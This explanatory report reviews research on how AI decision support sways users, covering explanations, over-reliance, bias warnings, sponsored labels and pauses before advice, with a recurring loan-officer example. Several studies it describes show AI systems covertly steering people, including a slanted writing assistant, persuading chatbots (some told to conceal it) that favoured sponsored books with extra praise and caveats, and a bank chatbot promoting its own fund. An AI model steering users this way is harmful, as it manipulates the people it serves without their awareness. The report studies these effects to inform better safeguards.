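For numerical judgments, there is even a best weight of advice. If the officer's errors and the system's are independent and neither is systematically too high or too low, the weight that makes her final estimate most accurate is

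best weight = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (the system's typical error)²]

When the officer and the system are equally accurate, the best weight for the system's estimate is 0.5, so the officer who moved from €100,000 to €130,000 moved by the right amount. If she is typically off by €20,000 and the system by €10,000, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, and she should have moved further, to €148,000. A bank that reduced the system's influence on her would make her estimates worse.

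Influence can also do harm when the user reasons well and the system is accurate. *2-Step Agent* (2026) models this mathematically. In the first step, a rational user updates her beliefs in response to a prediction, using Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. In the second, her new beliefs change her decision and so the outcome. In simulations, one mistaken belief at the start can be enough to make outcomes worse than with no decision support.

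A loan officer thinks that 20 of 100 applicants like the one in front of her would default. She knows that the system flags 80% of people who default and 20% of people who repay, so it would flag 16 of the 20 defaulters and 16 of the 80 others. A flag therefore raises her estimate of the risk from 20% to 50%. If the bank declines anyone whose risk is above 30%, the flag changes her decision. If she had started at 5%, the same flag would have raised her estimate to only about 17%, and her decision would have stayed the same. A trial that recorded only decisions would then have shown no influence, even though her estimate had more than tripled.

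Suppose she arrived at 20% because the applicant had missed several payments, and the system flagged the applicant for the same missed payments. The flag gives her almost no new information. If she believes it is based on separate information, she will still move to 50% and decline, counting the same evidence twice. Without the system, she would have stayed at 20% and approved the loan. She is mistaken about what information the system uses, though she is right about its accuracy and her arithmetic is correct. The bank could correct her mistake by telling her what the system uses.

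## What explanations of the model's output tell users, and what they leave out

An explanation of the model's output can show the loan officer that a flag is based on missed payments she has already counted. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes the questions that such explanations answer. The main ones are why the system produced this output, why it didn't produce another, what it would produce if the inputs changed, and how to get a different result. Explanations can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the whole model.

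These questions are all about the system. The officer can sometimes work out from the answers how much the recommendation should influence her, but she can hardly ever tell how much it actually influenced her.

### Four common forms

| Form | What the officer might see | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Two missed payments lowered the score by 40 points. Steady income raised it by 25." | Which inputs raised or lowered the score? |
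| Counterfactual explanation | "With €3,000 less debt, the recommendation would have been to approve." | What change in the inputs would change the output? |
| Confidence score | "Decline (62% confident)" | How likely is the recommendation to be right? |
| Model documentation | "Developed on loans from 2015 to 2022. Less accurate for applicants with short credit histories." | What is the model for, and how well does it work? |

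For a simple scorecard, the points in a feature attribution come directly from the weights. For a complex model, a program has to estimate the points. SHAP, a widely used method, does this by changing the inputs and recording how the output responds. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues warn in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that such explanations only approximate the model and can be incomplete or misleading.

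The officer can compare the attribution with her own reasons. If missed payments come first on both lists, she should give the recommendation little extra weight. But she can't tell from the match whether she would have thought of the missed payments without the system. To know that, she would need to have written down her reasons before she saw the screen.

A counterfactual explanation applies Vaassen's causal test to the model. If a small reduction in debt would have changed the recommendation, the officer learns that the case was close. The explanation doesn't show how the system influenced her decision, because that depends on what she would have decided about the same applicant if the system had recommended approval. Even if she, too, would have approved the applicant with €3,000 less debt, that comparison is between two different applicants.

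It is also unclear how well people understand counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did better than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though the participants weren't medical experts. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles of written explanation in scenarios such as a bank's refusal to lend to a 67-year-old retiree. Explanations that contrasted the outcome with an alternative, as counterfactuals do, were not the ones people preferred or understood best overall. Preferences depended on the person and the situation. These participants also read the explanations from the retiree's point of view, so their ratings are weak evidence of what would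 help the loan officer.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that recommendations with 62% confidence are right about 62% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that their language model's scores were poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks, and corrected them before showing them to anyone. A bank can't easily do the same for recommendations to decline, because it rarely learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Even from a well-calibrated score, the officer learns only how far to trust the recommendation. She could see the 62%, decide to be sceptical, and still decline the application because the word "decline" came first.

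Model documentation includes the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act will require. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, and the first is "What decision does it change?" According to the guide, the answer should state clearly what the tool is supposed to improve, such as further testing or a transfer of care, so it would describe the tool's intended effect rather than its actual effect.

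Still, of the four forms, only documentation could include a measured effect of the recommendation on officers' decisions. The other three each describe a single case, while documentation covers the model's use across many. The bank could therefore add how often its officers declined applications with and without the recommendation.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. The other version used eight features. For each version, some participants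 saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though following them exactly would have made their estimates more accurate on ordinary apartments.

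The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it gave full credit for every bathroom. The model's weights showed the cause of the error, yet participants who could see them corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Seeing the model's weights made participants worse at correcting its error, but this difference disappeared under two conditions. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the error as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights made no significant difference for them, but again made participants without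 the message worse at correcting the model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. They didn't measure attention directly, but the effect of the red message fits this explanation well. In the first two experiments, participants also saw their own guess of the model's prediction on the screen, which could have pulled their estimates towards it. The guess can't be the whole cause, because the problem remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step.

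An officer is most at risk when her screen shows the weights by default, the applicant is unusual, and nothing directs her attention to the file. For example, an applicant may have a very high income from a job that started last week. The scorecard gives full points for income, and an officer busy following the points may not ask how long that income will last. A real scorecard would probably also be harder to follow than the one in the experiment. In the first two experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model than the other groups and made larger errors in their own estimates.

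In a pilot study for the third experiment, participants priced each apartment, saw the model's prediction and revised their price before going on to the next. Even before seeing the prediction, people who had been shown the model's two simple weights gave estimates closer to it than other people did. They had apparently learned to price apartments as the model did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw this as a possible benefit of simple models, but it spoiled their measurement, so they changed the design.

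An officer who has memorized the scorecard may reach the same decision as the system before she opens its recommendation. If the bank measures the system's influence in the usual way, by comparing her judgments before and after she sees the recommendation, it will find very little change. A good explanation of the model can therefore increase the model's influence while making this comparison less able to detect it.

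### Explanations that point to the error

In those experiments, the weights were correct and the user had to notice that they didn't suit the case. An explanation can also reveal that the model is using the wrong information. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) examined whether clinicians notice when this happens in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

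The researchers asked each clinician to diagnose two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a sound model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table gives the change from that figure.

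| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations of the biased model revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Even so, clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the explanations may have helped somewhat. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without any AI.

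Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians didn't know that models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know this could see a highlighted bone and think the model had detected something subtle. The figure doesn't prove that a warning would have helped, and the researchers suggest other possible reasons, including that the clinicians lacked practice with such explanations and that the explanations were given as images.

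A loan officer would often find it harder than a doctor to recognise a flaw in a model from its explanation. A doctor has medical grounds for dismissing bone density as a sign of pneumonia. But if a loan officer sees that owning a dog lowered an applicant's score, she can't tell from the explanation whether this reflects a mistake or a real correlation, and research on dog ownership suggests the correlation could be real. She would need to know how the bank tested that input and whether lending policy allows her to count it.

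### How an explanation persuades

Explanations can also make users more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues studied this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that just following the AI would not give the best results. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and the others also saw an explanation.

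On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was 88% when an explanation of the recommended answer was added, and explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. The averages for the beer reviews and the law school questions combined two opposite effects, because explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

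The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, participants' accuracy was about 5% higher with an explanation of the recommended answer than with the confidence score alone. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and relied on the AI less. A lender can't count on this, since a loan officer may wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad.

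The law school questions show most clearly how the persuasion works. No software could produce sensible explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. Participants saw the argument for whichever answer the AI recommended. These arguments were reasons to agree with the AI's answer, unrelated to how the model had reached it. Participants who found an argument convincing had no competing argument to compare it with.

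A feature attribution describes the model, but it can also give users a justification they haven't fully checked. Suppose it shows that a short employment history counted against the applicant. The officer looks at the file and finds that the history is indeed short. She can now cite a true and relevant reason as grounds for refusal, although she hasn't checked whether it is sufficient. Similarly, the analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent justified their decisions with its arguments and rarely mentioned the agent.

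When the AI's confidence was low, some of Bansal and colleagues' participants also saw an argument for its second most likely answer. They agreed with the AI less often on those questions, so part of the persuasion evidently came from seeing only one side. But their final accuracy didn't improve significantly, because the opposing argument gave them a reason to doubt the recommendation without telling them which answer was correct.

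An explanation can also lower how much evidence users require. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, a recommendation alone lowered this threshold, and adding an explanation lowered it further. A bank that wants to measure the system's influence should therefore measure the explanation's effect separately. It can show some officers the recommendation alone and others the recommendation with its explanation, then compare their decisions.

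Users are unlikely to report any of this as a problem. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the best explanations, which a researcher had written, rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The difference was similar on the other two tasks, although the explanations hadn't made anyone significantly more accurate.

### Trust, responsibility and the Paderborn study

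Matschak and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind this persuasion. In March 2025, 200 people each judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants received no feedback.

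Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency has opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make that mistake. The harmful association was larger, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent adopted more wrong advice.

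However, the researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation. They waited until after the task to ask how transparent, competent and responsible people thought the AI was, so a participant who had just followed the AI several times might have called it competent to make sense of what she had done. Random assignment does support comparing people who saw an explanation with those who didn't, but that relationship is much weaker. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to wrong answers was 0.105, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people and could be chance in a sample of 200.

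On average, each participant gave up a right answer about once and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. If most of their first answers were right, they had more right answers to lose, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that bad advice persuaded them more than good advice.

The finding about responsibility needs a better test, because it would matter a great deal to a bank if it held up. An officer who reads a detailed list of reasons may feel that the system has already justified the decision, and so check the file less carefully. The study's results are consistent with this but can't establish it.

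### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Many studies have found that explanations improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of them, and in all eight the AI would have done better alone than with a person. In one study, on loan defaults, people with the AI's help scored 0.68 on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the AI alone scored 1. When the AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand it no better.

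Suppose a bank's officers follow 70% of the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and explanations raise this to 80%. If the system is right about 80 of 100 applicants, the officers' correct decisions rise from 62 to 68, because they follow 64 of the right recommendations instead of 56 and reject 4 of the wrong ones instead of 6. For a group in which the system is right about only 40 of 100 applicants, correct decisions fall from 46 to 44. The explanations only made the officers more compliant, but a bank that looked only at the total number of correct decisions in the first case would conclude that they had improved the officers' judgement.

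A test of explanations has to include wrong advice and report the results for right and wrong advice separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study in which all the diagnostic advice was correct. The study can show that explanations help clinicians accept good advice, but not whether explanations also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

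The model's recommendation often affects users' decisions more than the explanation that comes with it. The review of medical imaging describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last increase was not significant.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

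There are good reasons to keep offering explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person checking a written explanation of an answer about a passage still has to read the passage. It then makes sense for people either to accept the AI's answer or to work it out themselves.

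Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it recommended, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes, so it seems an explanation has to save a lot of effort to reduce over-reliance.

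The other studies varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much participants earned for correct answers. Some participants received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, which people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

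In a simplified form, it is worth checking a recommendation when

(chance that it is wrong) × (value of catching the mistake) > cost of checking

Suppose the officer thinks that one recommendation in ten is wrong and would spend an hour to avoid a bad decision. Checking a recommendation is then worth up to 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes of her time. If the explanation refers to a monthly income of €4,000, she will check it, because comparing that figure with a payslip takes two minutes. If it refers to "irregular cash flow", she might need forty minutes with the bank statements, so she signs without checking.

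The formula also shows how persuasion can cancel this benefit. If a fluent explanation convinces the officer that only one recommendation in forty is wrong, checking is worth only a minute and a half of her time, and she no longer looks at the payslip. The explanation has made checking easier but also made it seem less necessary. Which effect is stronger will depend on the system and the kind of file, so a bank would have to test it.

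Explanations are unusually useful for mazes. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and a route that crosses a wall is clearly invalid. Few explanations of a credit score can prove that the score is right. It may be true that the model lowered an applicant's score by 40 points for missed payments, and the applicant may still be a good risk. Anyone who looked could also see the mistake in the maze, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to know what the highlighted bone meant.

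The bank can still make some checks easy. If the explanation linked each input to its source document, the officer could catch a wrong income figure, or a missed payment that belongs to another customer with the same name. The links wouldn't help her with information the model never received. If the file contains a letter about parental leave that wasn't among the model's inputs, she can find every linked figure correct and still decline an applicant whom the letter would have led her to approve.

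## Warnings, labels and decision procedures that have been tested

Explaining the model's output does little to show the loan officer how that output affects her. Her bank could instead warn her that the system may sway her, label any recommendation that earns the vendor a fee, or require her to think about the file before she sees the model's output. Researchers have tested all three measures, though mostly on people recruited online and rarely on professionals at work.

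A measure may help the officer notice an influence she would otherwise have missed, change her decisions, or improve them, but it doesn't always do all three. She could notice that the system favours refusal and go along with it because she agrees. Or a warning could lead her to override the system more often, but mostly when it was right.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

The best-known experiments on warnings grew out of a study that didn't test them, Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). It asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Participants whose assistant favoured social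 media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of that group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who shared the assistant's opinion, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Yet those who disagreed were less likely to think the assistant had affected their argument, at about 20% compared with 34% of those who agreed. They may have been partly right, since they also accepted fewer suggestions, but people who notice that a system is slanted don't necessarily notice how the slant affects them.

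Jakesch later joined a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University that tested whether a warning would help. Their two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, some first read a list of the assistant's arguments, and some wrote alone. People with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect.

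About 30% of the people who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This suggests that reading the suggestions can be enough to shift attitudes. However, these people chose whether to accept suggestions, so they may have differed in other ways from the people who wrote alone.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work because similar measures had helped people resist misinformation.

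Participants noticed the assistant's influence as rarely as in 2023. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The questions have no agreed answers, so nobody could say whether the participants' opinions had become better or worse.

The researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning, because they divided 1,097 people among several groups and four topics. What the warning said also matters, and the two press accounts describe it differently. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias, while Science News compares it to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Someone who reads that an assistant makes mistakes will look for false statements, and a one-sided argument against the death penalty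 may not contain any.

Williams-Ceci mentions several possible reasons for the shift. People may bring their opinion into line with what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. Any of these would help explain why telling people about the assistant doesn't help much, because by the end they are responding partly to their own words. A loan officer who edits an assistant's draft assessment of an applicant is in much the same position.

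### A warning that changed minds for the worse

Some warnings reduce an AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to change the participants' minds while staying truthful.

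Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources on the opposite political side. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party they opposed. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the effect by roughly a quarter.

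Participants who read these warnings were more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and their beliefs changed less. Because ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, they ended up with more mistaken beliefs than participants who saw no warning. Among those who had held a belief firmly, 34% of people who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of people who read the stronger warning.

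Democrats and Republicans read warnings that made opposite claims about the same model's bias, and the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. A warning evidently doesn't have to be accurate to work. Naming the direction of the bias does seem to help, because the partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general notice. That notice, shown to another group, said only that language models have biases which AI companies try to correct.

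In the transcripts, participants wrote more and argued more after the stronger warning, which may be why it worked. People can argue with a chatbot, but autocomplete only shows them a possible ending to their own sentence. That difference may explain why warnings worked here and not in the *Science Advances* experiments, but the comparison is loose because the topics and wording also differed. The partisan warnings also appealed to political loyalty, and few people feel a similar loyalty about lending software.

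If a bank told its officers that the system was too strict with self-employed applicants, the officers would probably approve more of those applicants. The effect on the quality of their decisions would depend on whether the claim was true and whether the officers began to doubt the system only about self-employed applicants or about everyone.

### "Sponsored" labels on a chatbot's recommendations

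Unlike a general warning, a label marks the particular item someone has paid to promote. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested labels in an online bookshop with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

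Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased or had steered them, and if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. The table shows the average score.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
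| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone raised the rate at which people picked a sponsored book only slightly above the roughly 20% expected by chance. Persuasion more than doubled the rate. Most people who missed the persuasion had noticed no steering. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any, but about 80% of the books they named were correct.

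The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score and lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points. That drop could be due to chance, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a rise of about one point to a fall of about twelve. Persuasion had raised the rate 34 points above the neutral chatbot's, so even a twelve-point fall would have removed only about a third of the increase.

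The comparison has two weaknesses. Salvi and colleagues tested the labels in a second study, about two weeks after the one without them, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two versions. They also introduced the labels together with the warning, so the result does not show what effect either would have alone.

The detection score of 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels. A participant who read "Sponsored" beside a book might reasonably answer that the system wasn't biased, because it had disclosed the promotion. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without using it to judge the chatbot's advice.

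A label on a sponsored book gives the reader no reason to doubt a discouraging remark about a different book. The chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached caveats to the unsponsored books. The conversations in which they did this most were also the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this correlation doesn't show that the tactics caused the choices. Occasionally the chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

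It is hard to say whether anyone chose worse, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. To test how much participants valued their choice, the researchers let them swap the book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups.

Participants then learned the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and could decide again whether to keep their book. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuading chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the group that had used the search page. Roughly one in seven people who had kept a book the chatbot persuaded them to choose now gave it up. The fall was just as large in the group that had seen labels throughout, so participants apparently learned something from the full explanation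 that they hadn't learned from the labels. But someone who gives up a book she wanted and takes a dollar instead, because she resents how she came to choose the book, isn't obviously better off.

### Disclosing that someone profits

Lenders and financial advisers disclose a financial interest more often than they label a product. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 2,300 of the 3,700 participants were investors, and the others played banks or advisers. To test disclosure, the experiment compared 600 investors who had a neutral chatbot with 600 who had a chatbot from their bank. The bank's investors knew that the participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it.

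Greubel and colleagues found no sign that disclosure made investors sceptical, although they had predicted it would. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors with the bank's chatbot still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those with the neutral chatbot. When it promoted the better fund, the shares were 90.0% and 87.2%. The estimates can't rule out a benefit of up to about 9 percentage points when the advice was bad. The researchers also ran the groups one after another on different days, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

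This disclosure couldn't have helped investors much even if they had heeded it. They knew that the bank had an interest but not which fund it favored, and the chatbot was about as likely to promote the better fund as the worse. Averaged over both cases, about 63% of the bank's investors chose well, almost the same as the 63.7% who did so with no advice. A disclosure that made every investor ignore the chatbot would have changed many choices but raised the overall share who chose well by only about one percentage point. To do better, investors needed to know which fund paid the bank, or how to compare the fees.

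Human advisers in the same experiment also had a disclosed commission, and they influenced choices less than the bank's chatbot did. The study had no group whose human advisers kept their commission secret, so it can't show whether people are warier of a conflict of interest in a person than in a machine.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also affect the adviser who discloses it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when it stayed secret. Participants allowed for the conflict, but not enough, and their estimates were less accurate than without disclosure. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had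 given fair warning.

A chatbot has no conscience for a disclosure to ease, and in the book experiment the models' arguments for sponsored books were nearly the same with the labels as without. But the people who decide what a chatbot should promote may feel entitled to pursue their commercial interests harder once they have disclosed them. None of the chatbot experiments tests this, because the researchers set the system's aims themselves.

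Research on nudges, which steer choices without forbidding any option, has found that people respond similarly to disclosure. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal (2015) had people complete a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak, with one option already selected. Participants learned about the preselection either before they filled in the form or afterwards, when they could revise their answers, and it continued to influence them. Loewenstein and colleagues welcomed this result because it suggests that a nudge can be disclosed and still work, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect users from being steered.

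### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people can still be influenced after a warning, a deployer can change when they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of getting people to think before accepting a suggestion. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. Some had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI. The analysis included 199 people, and the simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

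| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the pauses restored a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by seeing its advice, but they made no significant difference over all the questions. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy when the AI was right was 72% with immediate advice and 67% with a pause. The pauses made people follow the AI less, and since it was right three times out of four, the mistakes they avoided and the good suggestions they turned down nearly balanced.

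Pauses would be the better choice if the AI were wrong more often, or if following a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one, as a bank might well think it does for very large loans. The results were weaker for participants' final choice of a replacement, which was a harder task. They got more answers right when the AI was wrong (9% compared with 3%), but the drop in over-reliance was not significant.

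The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting half a minute. Participants found the system more complex with a pause but were about as willing to use it, although Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to dislike being made to think.

A year later, Fogliato and colleagues tested deciding first with professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record provisional findings before they saw the tool's. Those who did agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a view first made them more independent of the AI but also more attached to that view. A loan officer who first writes down "approve" may likewise stick to that decision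 despite good advice against it.

A more drastic procedure is to give users no recommendation. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who had only tools for exploring interpretations were no more accurate than those who also received the AI's answer.

### An assistant that asks users to reflect

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company that began as a government unit, tested an AI assistant meant to make users pause and reflect during the conversation. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, divided into four groups. The first had no AI. The second could consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their assistant was instructed to help them reflect instead of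 giving answers.

The trial measured whether an AI assistant protected people from well-known errors of judgement. In one scenario, the organiser of a club meeting has paid for a hotel room and then learns that the local library offers a better room free of charge. Half the participants read that the organiser had already lost £300, and the other half read that the loss was only £30. The lost money shouldn't affect the choice, but without AI, the larger loss raised the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points. Among people who had to consult the advising assistant, the gap was 16 points. The reflective assistant did not significantly reduce the 29-point gap.

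In another scenario, a taxi driver takes the route that is less often late and happens to get stuck. Without AI, this one bad trip raised the share of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 percentage points. With the advising assistant, the increase was 10 points, significantly smaller than with either of the other versions. Advice therefore improved these choices more than invitations to reflect did.

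The advising assistant did harm when its advice was poor. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that also included the print edition. Half of them also saw a third offer, the print edition alone at the same high price, which nobody should want but can make the full package look like a bargain. This trick affected people who had to consult the assistant, but not people without AI. In BIT's own tests, the assistant could correctly explain that the useless offer pushes people towards the expensive package and then recommend that package as the logical choice, so a user could understand the trick and still fall for it.

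The reflective assistant made a clear difference only on a moral question. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of a train to save five people. Those who considered the diversion first gave more consistent answers after talking to the reflective assistant. This may or may not be an improvement, since, as BIT points out, there are moral grounds for treating the two cases differently, because pushing the man uses him as a means.

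When the researchers took the assistant away at the end of the session and set two similar problems, the groups showed no significant differences. The trial therefore found no lasting learning or harm from either version, but a few minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of both.

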